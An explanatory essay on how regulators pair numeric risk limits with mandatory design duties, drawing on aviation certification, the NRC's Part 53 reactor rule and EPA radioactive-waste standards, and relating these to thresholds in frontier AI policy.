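# Numeric Risk Limits and Mandatory Design Duties in the Regulation of AI

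## What are numeric risk limits and assurance duties?

A numeric risk limit is a rule that sets the highest acceptable probability, or expected amount, of a defined harm. An assurance duty is a legal duty to design, build, test or operate something in a certain way, however low the estimated risk is. A paired rule imposes both on the same applicant, who must meet the limit and also follow the required practice. Aviation and nuclear regulators often use paired rules. The clearest early example is the US standard for radioactive waste disposal, which lists its duties under the heading *Assurance requirements* in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of US federal rules.

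Governments and companies are deciding whether numeric risk limits or assurance duties belong in rules for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies committed to set thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable without mitigation (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, 2024). The commitments did not specify whether a threshold should be an estimate of risk, a level of model ability or something else. According to a note in the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of expert discussions at a later summit, the various kinds of threshold also have no universally accepted definitions. For example, OpenAI's 2023 safety policy used "risk thresholds" for what Koessler and colleagues classify as capability thresholds.

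### Risk, limits and duties

In its guide *ALARP "at a glance"*, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, defines a risk as the likelihood that a hazard will cause harm, together with a measure of that harm. For example, water on a staircase is a hazard, and the risk is how likely someone is to slip on it, combined with how badly they would be hurt.

Some analysts multiply the probability of a harm by its severity to get an expected amount of harm. This is convenient, but it gives the same result, one expected death, for one certain death and for a one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand deaths, which a regulator may want to treat very differently. According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators' limits on deaths seem more often to consist of several pairs of probability and severity.

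A usable limit has to specify the harm, the probability and the period or activity to which the probability applies. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, sets such a limit for airliners. Its regulation requires any "catastrophic" failure condition, one that would kill two or more people and usually destroy the aircraft, to be "extremely improbable". Its guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), defines this as an average probability on the order of one in a billion or less per flight hour. The average covers the whole working life of every aircraft of the type. If a type flies 50 million hours in total, a failure condition exactly at the limit has about one chance in twenty of ever happening.

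Koessler and colleagues sketch a possible limit for AI, under which the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause a stated amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a stated number of percentage points.

The same aviation guidance contains an example of an assurance duty. Designers must assume that any single component will fail during a flight, "regardless of its probability", and must ensure that the failure would not be catastrophic. A manufacturer must therefore design for a part's failure even when its data show that the part is highly reliable. Together, the numeric limit and this duty require that a catastrophic failure condition be extremely improbable and that it not result from a single failure.

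### An invented example

Suppose a law sets two conditions for chemical plants. The yearly probability of a disastrous explosion must not exceed one in 100,000, and no plant may rely on a single safeguard to prevent such an explosion.

One plant has a dangerous pressure surge about once in 100 years. A relief valve then opens and prevents the explosion, except that it sticks once in every 10,000 surges. The estimated chance of disaster is 1/100 × 1/10,000, or one in a million per year. That is ten times better than the limit, and the plant still breaks the law, because everything depends on the one valve. The owner could respond in several ways:

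| Design | Estimated yearly chance of disaster | Meets the limit? | Fulfils the duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original valve alone | 1 in 1,000,000 | Yes | No |
| A better valve alone, sticking 1 time in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 | Yes | No |
| Original valve plus a crude backup, sticking 1 time in 10 | 1 in 10,000,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Two cheap valves, each sticking 1 time in 20 | 1 in 40,000 | No | Yes |

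The better valve and the crude backup give the same risk estimate, but only the backup makes the plant lawful. The difference between them matters if someone has misjudged the main valve. If that valve actually sticks one time in ten, whichever model the owner bought, the yearly probability of disaster is one in 1,000 with a single valve and one in 10,000 with the backup.

All of this assumes that the two valves fail independently. The FAA treats any set of failures as a "single failure" unless the applicant can show they are independent. By that definition, two valves that share a power supply may count as one safeguard.

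### Where the estimates come from

The valve calculation is a small probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates total risk from the probabilities of individual accident sequences. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes the full-scale method in its *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment*. Analysts first name the outcome to prevent, such as damage to a reactor's fuel. They then list the events that could start an accident, such as a broken cooling pipe, and estimate how often each occurs. For each event, they work out which combinations of further failures would lead to the outcome. They multiply the event's frequency by the probabilities of the failures in each sequence, then add up the results for all the sequences. They also include human error, with probabilities based on training, procedures and the conditions people would face.

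The analysis produces a range of values for each outcome. The NRC attributes this range to chance, imperfect information and the greater complexity of reality compared with any model. The range is relatively narrow for core damage, wider for the amount of radioactive material that would escape, and widest for illness and economic loss, partly because these depend on the wind. A limit on core damage is therefore easier to check than a limit on deaths, but it is one or two steps removed from the harm that people care about.

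The crude backup valve is an example of defence in depth, which means arranging several protective layers so that the failure of one does not cause the harm. The NRC glossary entry *Defense in depth* lists layers used in the nuclear industry, including physical barriers, access controls, duplicate safety systems of different designs, and emergency response. An applicant may gather the calculations and the evidence about layers into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the chemical plant, the safety case would contain the surge records, the valve tests and proof that the valves do not share a weakness.

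### Reducing risk below the limit

Many regulators set two limits on risk. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, one below the lower limit is broadly acceptable, and the operator must make any risk in between "as low as reasonably practicable". Koessler and colleagues report that the British nuclear industry's limits on the risk of death to a member of the public are one in 10,000 and one in a million per plant-year.

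"As low as reasonably practicable" is a duty to keep reducing risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The test deliberately favours safety, so a measure can be compulsory even if it costs more than its benefits are worth. The test goes back to a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. In the HSE's illustration, spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, while spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously proportionate.

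This duty resembles an assurance duty but has a different effect when the estimated risk is low. Suppose an explosion at the plant with one valve would kill 150 people, the backup costs £1 million and the plant will run for 40 years. The backup removes nine tenths of a one-in-a-million yearly risk, which prevents about 0.005 expected deaths over 40 years, at roughly £185 million per death prevented. The owner would have a strong argument for leaving the backup out, but that argument would fail under the invented law because the law bans relying on a single safeguard.

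In practice the gap is often narrower. HSE inspectors settle most cases by comparing what an operator does with recognised good practice, and an operator who departs from it must show that the alternative controls the risk at least as well. If two valves were good practice in the industry, the owner would probably need two. A new technology may have no recognised good practice, and then the HSE goes back to comparing the risk with the cost of reducing it.

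### Four ways to join a limit and a duty

Regulators have joined numeric limits and design duties in four ways, and one regulation can use several of them.

1. The applicant must meet both, independently. The FAA's rule on catastrophic failures works like this, and so does Part 53, a reactor-licensing rule that the NRC finalised in March 2026, as reported in Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). Part 53 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires measures for defence in depth and, separately, an analysis whose measures of risk satisfy objectives acceptable to the NRC. A surplus on one side cannot make up for a shortfall on the other. The numbers themselves are not in that provision, though. Applicants propose their own measures, and Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53*, a critique by a US research group, predicts that most will fall back on established benchmarks.

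2. The duty grows with the severity of the harm. Nobody can exhaustively test a complex flight-control computer, because it has too many possible states. The FAA therefore accepts development assurance: required planning, review and verification meant to catch design errors whose probability cannot be calculated. How rigorous this work must be depends on what a malfunction would do to the aircraft. Passenger entertainment, whose failure should have no effect on safety, needs little more than a check that it cannot disturb other systems. A developer cannot earn lighter scrutiny of a flight-control computer by arguing that it will hardly ever malfunction.

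3. The duty compensates for uncertainty in the estimate. Part 53 requires defence in depth "to compensate for uncertainties in the analysis", including those about modelling, barriers, equipment and staff. A duty of this form survives a low estimate, but it may shrink when the estimate becomes more certain. The NRC's backgrounder describes the same exchange: with a firmer analysis, a smaller safety margin can give equal confidence.

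4. The duty replaces the estimate where none can be made. So many circumstances can lead to the evacuation of an airliner that the FAA considers the probability of the relevant failures impossible to determine. It has excepted emergency lighting and certain escape equipment from the probability requirement, and requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. Pilots' mistakes get similar treatment. The FAA does not consider numerical estimates of them feasible, so applicants have specialists check that a crew would recognise a warning and could act on it in time.

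These forms overlap in Part 53, which ties defence in depth to uncertainty but also sets a floor. The safety analysis may not rely exclusively on one design feature, human action or control, "no matter how robust". The Breakthrough Institute objects that a fully risk-informed rule would let defence in depth vary with uncertainty, with no minimum. The objection is reasonable where analysts can measure the uncertainty well. Where they cannot, a duty that shrinks as confidence grows depends heavily on the applicant's opinion of its own analysis, whereas the floor applies regardless of that opinion.

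### Duties that depend on a threshold

The invented law required a second safeguard at every plant. If it had required one only at plants storing more than 100 tonnes of the chemical, that would have been a conditional duty, which applies only once a stated threshold is crossed. A severity-scaled duty is stricter where the potential harm is worse. For example, a law could require monthly valve inspections where an explosion could reach houses and yearly inspections where it could damage only the plant.

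AI companies' own policies rely heavily on conditional duties. A frontier AI framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it assesses and which safeguards it applies as its models become more capable. The usual trigger is a capability threshold, a level of AI ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. A typical candidate is the ability to give useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. Once a model reaches the threshold, the developer may proceed only with the extra safeguards.

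Law can use other triggers. The EU's AI Act classifies general-purpose models as posing "systemic risk" if their training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and their providers must then evaluate the models, report serious incidents and protect them against intrusion. Computation is easy to count but a poor measure of danger. Ability is a better guide but harder to measure, and risk, which regulators ultimately want to control, is the hardest to estimate. For that reason, Koessler and colleagues recommended in 2024 that companies use numeric risk limits mainly to set capability thresholds, and base day-to-day decisions on those thresholds. A company would choose a risk limit, map the routes from a model's abilities to actual harm, and set the threshold at the level of ability where the risk would exceed the limit without further safeguards.

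A conditional duty is also an assurance duty only if the developer must apply the safeguard once a model crosses the threshold, and cannot skip it by arguing that the risk is low. If tests understate what the model can do and so miss the crossing, the duty never begins, and only duties that apply to every model remain in force.

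## Why demand design duties when the numbers already look good?

A risk estimate holds only if the analysis behind it is sound, and a safety test that misses a danger is one example of how that analysis can fail. When an engineer reports a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, that is the chance if the theory, the model and the arithmetic are all correct. The chance that they are wrong or incomplete is called model uncertainty. For very small risks, it can matter far more than the estimate itself, which is the main reason to impose design duties on an applicant whose numbers already look good.

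### The chance that the analysis is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, derive the point from a basic rule of probability. Let p be the estimated probability of disaster, e the chance that the analysis has a serious flaw, and q the probability of disaster if it does. Then:

true risk = (1 − e)p + eq

"True risk" here means the best overall estimate after allowing for the chance that the analyst is wrong. Suppose the reported risk, p, is one in a billion, the chance that the analysis is flawed, e, is one in 1,000, and the chance of harm if it is flawed, q, is one in 100. The term (1 − e)p is still about one in a billion, but eq is 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one in 100,000. The total is therefore about 10,000 times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Ord and colleagues use a lower q of one in 1,000 in their example and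 still get a risk 1,000 times the reported one.

With the same e and q, a larger estimated risk, such as one in 1,000, rises by only about 1%. The estimate is informative as long as p is well above eq, which here is one in 100,000. Below that, a lower p is little evidence of a lower risk. A regulator can therefore rely heavily on applicants' calculations if its limit is one in 1,000, but not if its limit is one in a billion, unless the chance of a serious flaw is below one in ten million (again taking q as one in 100).

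The safety debate over the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, included an extremely low risk estimate. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal analysis, reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10^-40 that the machine would cause a black-hole disaster. Almost any chance of a mistake in the physics is larger than that. The collider may still be safe, because q may also be tiny, but the case for its safety has to rest on e and q rather than on the 10^-40.

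Ord and colleagues argue that when the estimated risk, p, is extremely low, allowing for error in the analysis raises the total, because practically any other value is higher. They accept that for ordinary estimates, a flawed analysis could just as easily have overstated the risk. I would add, however, that where analysts have deliberately used pessimistic assumptions, some of their errors will have made p too high.

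Another objection is that no applicant could ever meet this standard, because every analysis might be flawed. Ord and colleagues reply that a separate argument for the same conclusion reduces the doubt, if it does not share the original's weaknesses. If two analyses each had a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and the flaws were unrelated, the chance that both were flawed would be one in a million. Teams tend to share textbooks, data and software, so the gain is smaller in practice.

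### How often do analyses go wrong?

Ord and colleagues split e into the chances that the background theory is inadequate, that the model applies the theory badly, and that someone made a mistake in the calculations. Small doubts add up. An analyst who is 99.9% sure of the theory, 99% sure of the model and 99.9% sure of the calculations already has an e of about 1.2%.

Fields that keep some record of mistakes provide evidence of how often they occur. A statistical study of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if all of them received the scrutiny that top journals do. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of drug administrations, even though the arithmetic is simple and lives depend on it. Roughly 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly from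 rounding and copying. Large engineering projects make mistakes too. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one team's software used imperial units and another's expected metric ones.

None of this measures the error rate of safety analyses that a regulator has reviewed, which probably get more checking than a journal article. Many errors also don't change the conclusion. But journals retract only the papers whose flaws somebody has noticed. A value of one in 1,000 for e therefore seems reasonable, perhaps generous, for a complicated analysis of a new technology. There is much less evidence about q, which Ord and colleagues call generally even harder to evaluate. The formula cannot supply a figure for a licence, but it does give a regulator good grounds for refusing to treat a very low p as sufficient.

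### What a duty changes

The formula also lets us compare ways to improve a design. The table starts from the worked example and changes one thing at a time.

| What the applicant does | Estimate (p) | Chance of a flaw (e) | Risk if flawed (q) | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Buys parts that fail 1,000 times less often | 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 100,000 |
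| Hires reviewers who catch nine flaws in ten | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 1 million |
| Adds a backup, unaffected by the flaw, that fails 1 time in 100 | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 10 million |

The better parts improve the reported figure most but leave the overall risk unchanged. An applicant whose licence depended only on p would buy them anyway. Duties to review and verify a design reduce e, while duties to provide backups, barriers or emergency plans reduce q. These duties can be worthwhile even when they barely change the official estimate, or change it from one negligible number to another. The backup in the table reduces the overall risk only because the flaw does not disable it too.

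Engineers followed this logic long before anyone wrote down the formula. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, separates risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are unknown or too imprecise to use. The traditional safety factor deals with both. A bridge with a safety factor of two can bear twice the greatest load its designers expect. The extra strength covers heavier loads and weaker materials, which statistics can partly describe. It also covers human error, unknown kinds of failure, and flaws in the theory of how the bridge might fail. Hansson doubts that a calculation could correct for the possibility that it is itself wrong, so designers allow for that possibility by adding extra strength.

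*Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) collects 24 such principles from the engineering literature and sorts them into four groups: removing the hazard altogether, keeping reserves of strength, making equipment fail safely, and procedural safeguards. They argue that the difference between risk and uncertainty explains important features of these practices, which look odd if the only purpose of safety engineering is to lower a known probability. Sweden's plan for nuclear waste, for example, surrounds a copper canister with clay and puts both deep in rock. Hansson writes that the whole series of barriers would not be necessary by the usual standards of probabilistic risk assessment. The clay and the rock are there partly in case the copper fails for a reason missing from the calculations.

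Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. An economic analysis puts the cost of lifeboats at more than $1 billion per life saved. Hansson thinks a good engineer should fit the lifeboats anyway, because the calculations may be wrong, and if they are, the result would be disastrous.

I think that is the right answer, but it depends on how much doubt there is. If model uncertainty makes sinking 10,000 times more likely than the plan implies, as in the worked example, lifeboats cost around $100,000 per life saved and are well worth buying. If it makes sinking only ten times more likely, they still cost $100 million per life. The possibility that an analysis is wrong therefore justifies some extra protection, but not an unlimited amount.

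### Applicants calculate their own numbers

The flaws described so far have been unintentional. In most licensing systems, however, the company that wants the licence also produces the risk estimate, and the regulator reviewing it usually has less time and knows less about the design.

An applicant can greatly lower a risk estimate without lying. A risk assessment contains many choices on which competent people differ, such as which failure data to use or how quickly an operator would react. If an applicant makes five such choices and each time picks a defensible value that halves the estimate, the result is 32 times lower than it would otherwise be.

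A risk limit also selects for errors in the applicant's favour. Suppose developers submit 1,000 designs for approval and only 100 meet the limit. The analysis passes all 100, but it wrongly passes one in 100 of the other 900. The regulator then approves 109 designs, nine of which break the limit. The analysis was wrong for fewer than 1% of the designs submitted but for about 8% of those approved. An approved design is therefore more likely to have been misjudged than the method's general error rate suggests.

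Design duties are harder than numeric limits to satisfy on paper alone, because an inspector can see whether a plant has a second valve and test it. Inspectors can't directly observe a one-in-a-million probability of failure, and even years of good operation are weak evidence about failures that rare. But a company can still meet a duty with a low-quality backup or one that shares a power supply with the main system, so inspectors need to judge the backup's quality and independence as well as check that it exists.

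The NRC met a related problem while writing Part 53, its new licensing rule for reactors. The draft would have required fresh approval for plant changes that reduced a safety margin by 25%. According to the agency's published replies to comments (NRC 2026), one commenter warned that companies might avoid claiming or building in margins so that later changes would not trigger a review. The NRC agreed that a specific figure might cause problems in practice, revised the provision and left the matter to guidance. The 25% figure was a trigger for review rather than a limit on total risk, but it raised the same worry that companies will design around a number once it has consequences.

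### What duties leave open

A rule made only of duties also has serious weaknesses. The most basic is that it does not define how much safety is enough. Designers can ask "what if this safeguard fails?" about the main valve, then the backup, then the backup's backup, and without a limit they have no obvious place to stop. The formula does not help by itself, because anyone who wants another layer can assume a larger e. Fulfilling a duty also does not guarantee a low risk. In the invented chemical plant, two cheap valves satisfied the rule against relying on a single safeguard but still left the risk above the limit.

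Duties can also outlive their usefulness. In *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System* (1999), the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards complained of "seemingly arbitrary appeals to defense in depth" that had blocked changes which quantitative analysis seemed to support. For example, concern about keeping every barrier had made the agency reluctant to develop new limits on leaks from steam generator tubes and had delayed requirements for digital control systems. The committee still valued defence in depth, but it wanted the agency to justify each measure as necessary and sufficient, as quantitatively as possible.

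In a paper attached to that letter, Sorensen, Apostolakis and colleagues add that regulators react more strongly to an apparent gap in safety than to evidence that a rule or a plant system is unnecessary. This is understandable, since regulators get blamed for accidents but don't pay for extra equipment. Over time, though, it leads to many requirements that cost money and do little.

Design duties can also miss dangers. Regulators had built up the American reactor rules piece by piece, without considering the plant as a single system. According to Sorensen, Apostolakis and colleagues, analysts did not identify some important accident sequences until they developed probabilistic risk assessment. One was the "interfacing-systems" accident, in which high-pressure cooling water enters pipes meant for lower pressure and breaks them. The leak can then bypass the containment building, the thick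 structure around the reactor that is one of the plant's main protective layers.

That history shows why a regulator that pairs a numeric limit with design duties has reason to demand the number even if it does not trust the number enough to rely on it. An assessment can be too uncertain to establish that a risk is below one in a million and still be useful for finding the weakest part of a design. Comparisons between parts of one plant are often more reliable than the estimate of total risk, because some errors affect both parts being compared. The limit gives the applicant a reason to do the assessment properly and fix the weaknesses it reveals. It also rules out designs that are plainly too dangerous, whatever safeguards they have.

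Applicants who must meet both a numeric limit and design duties pay for two kinds of compliance, and sometimes one of them will turn out to have been unnecessary. That is easier to defend for a reactor than for a product whose worst failure is an inconvenience. Ord and colleagues point out that an extra one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths warrants further study, while the same extra chance of a house fire does not.

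### Structuralists and rationalists

Most reactor experts accept some version of both arguments but disagree about which should govern when a good estimate and a design rule conflict. Sorensen, Apostolakis and colleagues gave the two camps the names still in use.

Structuralists treat layered protection as a requirement in itself. They ask what would happen if each barrier failed, and insist on a balance between preventing accidents, stopping them early and limiting the harm. A reactor therefore needs a containment building and an emergency plan, however unlikely anyone thinks they are to be used. According to the paper, American practice had followed this model up to that point.

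Rationalists want layers of protection to match the uncertainties they find through analysis. They first set numeric criteria, then assess whether the design meets them, and then examine how uncertain that assessment is, especially where it may be incomplete. They then add protection to compensate for the remaining uncertainty. They still use judgement, but only after taking the analysis as far as it can go.

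Rationalists and structuralists can disagree even about whether a reactor needs a containment building. In its letter, the committee supposes a reactor whose core suffers damage once in 10,000 years. Earlier NRC research indicated that a containment that failed in about half of such accidents would generally be enough to meet the agency's goal for the risk of prompt death. A strict rationalist might accept such a containment, and the committee noted that a reactor with no containment at all could conceivably meet a limit on large early releases of radioactivity. A structuralist would find a reactor without a containment unacceptable even if it met the limit.

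To make the rationalist position safer, the committee suggested that the regulator limit the uncertainty of the release estimate, as well as core damage and large early releases. A design that was too uncertain would need another layer of protection, perhaps a better containment, or an estimate so low that the uncertainty mattered less. This is probably the best alternative to a fixed design duty, because it makes applicants compensate for uncertainty and defines when they have done enough.

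Its weakness is that an assessment can measure only the uncertainties it includes. The committee gave the example of fire. Analysts could estimate, with heavy reliance on subjective guesses, how often a fire would damage the cables of two redundant systems, but they left out the effects of smoke. For such cases the committee fell back on prescribing specific measures, such as smoke barriers and strict inspections of critical areas. It also accepted that experts would have to use judgement in setting any limit on uncertainty.

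Sorensen, Apostolakis and colleagues proposed a similar compromise. The regulator would keep structuralist requirements for the main lines of defence, including the balance between prevention and mitigation, and use rationalist methods for the detail below them. They expected the rationalist approach to eventually provide the stronger foundation, once risk models could handle most of what matters. They also conceded that neither approach offered a reliable way to tell when there was enough defence in depth. Both ultimately depend on knowledgeable people discussing the uncertainties and agreeing.

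The 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan tested confidence in the layered approach. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Implementation of Defence in Depth at Nuclear Power Plants* reviews the lessons and concludes that the approach remains valid and that the accident reinforced its importance. That conclusion supports keeping several layers, but it does not settle whether their number should be fixed or depend on an analysis.

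### Both sides in one reactor rule

The argument came up again when the NRC wrote Part 53. The agency published the final text, *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026), on 30 March, and it took effect a month later. Reactor companies may use it instead of the older licensing rules, which were developed around large water-cooled reactors.

Part 53 strengthened the legal basis for both overall risk measures and defence in depth. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024), overall measures of plant risk had informed NRC decisions for decades without being a formal requirement. Part 53 requires an analysis of overall risk. Defence in depth had been a philosophy behind many specific rules, but in 1999 Sorensen, Apostolakis and colleagues could find no official definition of it.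 The Code of Federal Regulations now defines it as two or more independent and redundant layers.

Section 53.250, on defence in depth, contains elements of both philosophies. Paragraph (a) is rationalist because it ties protection to uncertainties in the analysis, and paragraph (b) lists the uncertainties to address. Paragraph (c) is structuralist because it sets a minimum requirement that bars exclusive reliance on any single feature.

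The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, asked the NRC to delete the whole section. According to the NRC's summary, the association pointed out that the older rules had no such requirement and achieved the same end by applying a philosophy. It objected that the section prescribed measures rather than outcomes. It cited a 2019 decision about valves in a reactor designed by NuScale, a US company, as a precedent for dropping fixed design criteria that risk analysis shows to be unnecessary. If the section had to stay, the association wanted the prohibition in (c) replaced with a statement that defence in depth "may include" extra margin and redundant layers.

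The NRC refused. It replied that the older rules could do without a general requirement because they prescribed the layers for water-cooled reactors one by one. Part 53 lets applicants choose their own approach, so without an explicit requirement, an applicant might put all its effort into preventing accidents and have nothing to limit the damage if one happened, or the reverse. The same reasoning applies well beyond reactors. The more freedom a regulator gives over methods, the more it needs some minimum requirement that does not depend on the method chosen.

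The NRC made one change to the draft, which had barred reliance on a single feature. The final rule bars only "exclusive" reliance. The NRC contrasts this with the older "single failure criterion", which concerns whether a component's failure would prevent it from doing its safety job. Under Part 53, a component may fail completely as long as the safety case does not depend on it alone across the range of events. The ban also does not cover "design-basis accidents", the standard accidents that designers use to set requirements for the most important safety equipment. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, wanted to include them, but the NRC declined, saying that it already analyses them conservatively and for a narrower purpose.

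Two other commenters asked the NRC to keep (a) and remove (b) and (c), which would have left a purely rationalist rule. They argued that (c) applies even when the applicant has adequately addressed the uncertainties. The NRC replied that naming the uncertainties makes licensing more predictable, and that the idea behind (c) resembles international standards and an industry method it had already approved.

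When asked to acknowledge that precision matters less if the estimated risk is far below the target, the NRC agreed with the premise. A wide margin can help determine how rigorous the analysis must be and how much protection, including defence in depth, the plant needs. But the ban on relying exclusively on the numbers still applies. In practice this is close to the compromise of 1999, which set a fixed minimum at the top level and left room for analysis below it.

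### What counts as safe enough?

Part 53 is less definite about the limit. The obvious candidates were the quantitative health objectives that the NRC adopted in 1986 to express the principle that nuclear power should not add significantly to the other risks people face. For someone living near a plant, they correspond to a yearly risk of about one in two million of dying soon after a reactor accident, and one in 500,000 of developing a fatal cancer later. In March 2024 the agency's commissioners rejected a plan to write these objectives into the rule. Applicants may use them or propose other measures and targets for approval.

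Few commenters were satisfied with this. One wanted the objectives in the rule because they put health ahead of efficiency. Others wanted the NRC to stop mentioning the objectives because they feared the objectives would become compulsory in practice. The Union of Concerned Scientists called the requirement subjective and said it would complicate the goal of making new reactors as safe as existing ones. The NRC kept its approach and said that no single requirement determines whether a plant is "safe enough", because the rules provide that assurance together.

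The Breakthrough Institute objects to both the missing standard and the retained design rule. It argues that applicants gain flexibility but face an implicit standard that is less clear than an explicit one. It also argues that the limit on relying on single features can force designers to add layers to a reactor that already has strong inherent safety, making it more complex without materially changing its risk. Inherent safety is protection that comes from the physics of a design, such as a nuclear reaction that slows down as the fuel gets hotter.

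I think the complaint about the missing standard is the stronger of the two. If applicants propose the measure and the target as well as calculating the result, the incentive problem grows, and the NRC has to rely on its review where it could otherwise rely on a published number. The agency's best defence is that some common measures do not fit every technology. "Core damage", for instance, may mean little in a reactor whose fuel is already molten. But that is a better reason to vary the intermediate measures than to leave open how much risk to the neighbours is acceptable, since a death from radiation is the same harm whatever the reactor's design.

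An extra layer may barely change p and still greatly reduce q, so whether it "materially changes" risk depends on which risk is meant. The Breakthrough Institute's objection is therefore strongest where the protective physics is simple and thoroughly tested, so that e is very small. New reactors often have attractive physics but little operating history, which makes it hard to know whether e is small enough. The NRC has also eased the burden somewhat by letting an inherent characteristic count as part of the defence if tests, analysis or experience support it.

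The dispute has since moved to the older rules. In mid-2026, the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposed letting companies under those rules submit risk-informed or performance-based alternatives to prescriptive requirements, and depart from the general design criteria without a formal exemption. The proposal responds to a 2025 executive order, and the NRC estimates that the whole package, which covers much else, would save the agency and the industry $1.86 billion. For existing types of reactor, many fixed design requirements would become defaults that a company could replace if its analysis persuaded the regulator.

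## How do US radioactive waste rules combine limits and duties?

Reactor waste stays dangerous for many thousands of years, so nobody can check an estimate of disposal risk against experience. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) still had to write a disposal standard, and it published Part 191 of the federal environmental regulations with a long explanation in the Federal Register (1985). Part 191 limits how much radioactivity may escape from a repository over 10,000 years. It also contains six assurance requirements on choosing, building and watching over the site.

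The standard covers spent reactor fuel, the "high-level" waste left after reprocessing that fuel, and "transuranic" waste. Transuranic waste is mostly clothing, tools and sludge contaminated with plutonium and similar elements during nuclear weapons work. The Department of Energy (DOE) builds the repositories, and the NRC licenses those for high-level waste and commercial fuel.

### How much may escape?

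Over the 10,000 years after disposal, a repository must have:

- less than one chance in 10 of releasing more than the quantities in a table, and
- less than one chance in 1,000 of releasing more than ten times those quantities.

Only releases that reach the "accessible environment" count, which means the air, the land surface, rivers, oceans, and any rock or groundwater outside a controlled area around the site. The controlled area may extend up to five kilometres from the waste. Radioactivity that stays in the rock inside it does not count, because that rock is part of the barrier.

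The EPA expected the stricter quantities to apply to slow leaks and fairly likely disruptions, such as someone drilling into the repository by accident. It allowed ten times as much for rarer events, such as movement of a fault. It set no limit on releases with less than one chance in 1,000 of happening, so a repository with a one-in-2,000 chance of an enormous release could comply. The EPA saw no benefit in regulating events such as a new volcano in a region without volcanoes.

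The table sets a separate allowance for each radioactive substance, in curies, a unit of radioactivity. For every 1,000 tonnes of reactor fuel, the allowance is 100 curies of plutonium, 10,000 of technetium-99 or 10 of thorium-230. For a repository holding the waste from 50,000 tonnes, the allowances are 50 times as large, so 5,000 curies of plutonium or 500,000 of technetium-99. If several substances escape, analysts divide each release by its own allowance, and the results may not add up to more than one. A release of 4,000 curies of plutonium and 300,000 of technetium-99 from this repository gives 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, which is over the limit even though each amount is within its own allowance.

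### Where the table came from

The EPA derived the table from a projected number of deaths. It modelled several repositories, each holding the waste from 100,000 tonnes of fuel, and estimated that they would cause between about ten and a little over 100 premature cancer deaths in 10,000 years. It then estimated how many people the uranium ore would have killed if miners had left it in the ground. This second estimate ranged from ten to 100,000 deaths, depending on the assumptions.

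The EPA used these two results to settle on 1,000 deaths per 100,000 tonnes, about ten times what it expected from most of the model repositories. The EPA also called this figure the midpoint of the range for unmined ore, which ran from ten to 100,000 deaths. That is correct only on a logarithmic scale, since the ordinary average of ten and 100,000 is about 50,000.

For each substance, the agency worked out how many curies would cause 1,000 deaths. It divided that number by 100 to get an allowance equivalent to ten deaths per 1,000 tonnes of fuel, then rounded the allowance to the nearest power of ten. The rounding alone can raise or lower an allowance by a factor of about three.

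The EPA called the figure of 1,000 deaths a speculative calculation, useful mainly for comparing one disposal system with another. The models were based on the assumptions that the population and death rates at the time would persist for 10,000 years, and that any dose of radiation, however small, adds proportionally to the risk of cancer. A total of 1,000 deaths over that period averages one every ten years, while cancer was then killing about 350,000 Americans a year.

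Some commenters objected to using unmined ore as a benchmark. They argued that a natural risk is not automatically acceptable, since governments sometimes clean up natural radioactivity, and that a repository may move the risk from one community to another. The EPA's Science Advisory Board thought the limit was too strict compared with other risks that society accepts, and recommended relaxing it by at least a factor of ten.

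The EPA kept the limit, largely because repositories could meet it at little extra cost. It added that it might have chosen a considerably different standard if repositories had performed less well. The limit is therefore based at least as much on what good engineering could achieve as on any judgement about tolerable harm. The agency also had practical reasons for choosing 10,000 years, which was long enough to distinguish good sites from poor ones and short enough that major geological change was unlikely.

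### What counts as proof?

DOE must show a "reasonable expectation" that a repository will stay within the limit. The EPA avoided "reasonable assurance", the phrase in NRC rules, because people had come to associate it with a level of confidence that might be unattainable for such long projections. Under the EPA's guidance, not every plausible projection has to meet the limit. Officials should rely on the more realistic ones and may supplement the calculations with qualitative judgement.

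The NRC doubted that the standard should use numeric probabilities. It argued that estimates of rare geological events could be too uncertain to show whether a repository complied, and proposed verbal categories instead. The EPA kept numeric probabilities but made both ten times more lenient than in its 1982 draft.

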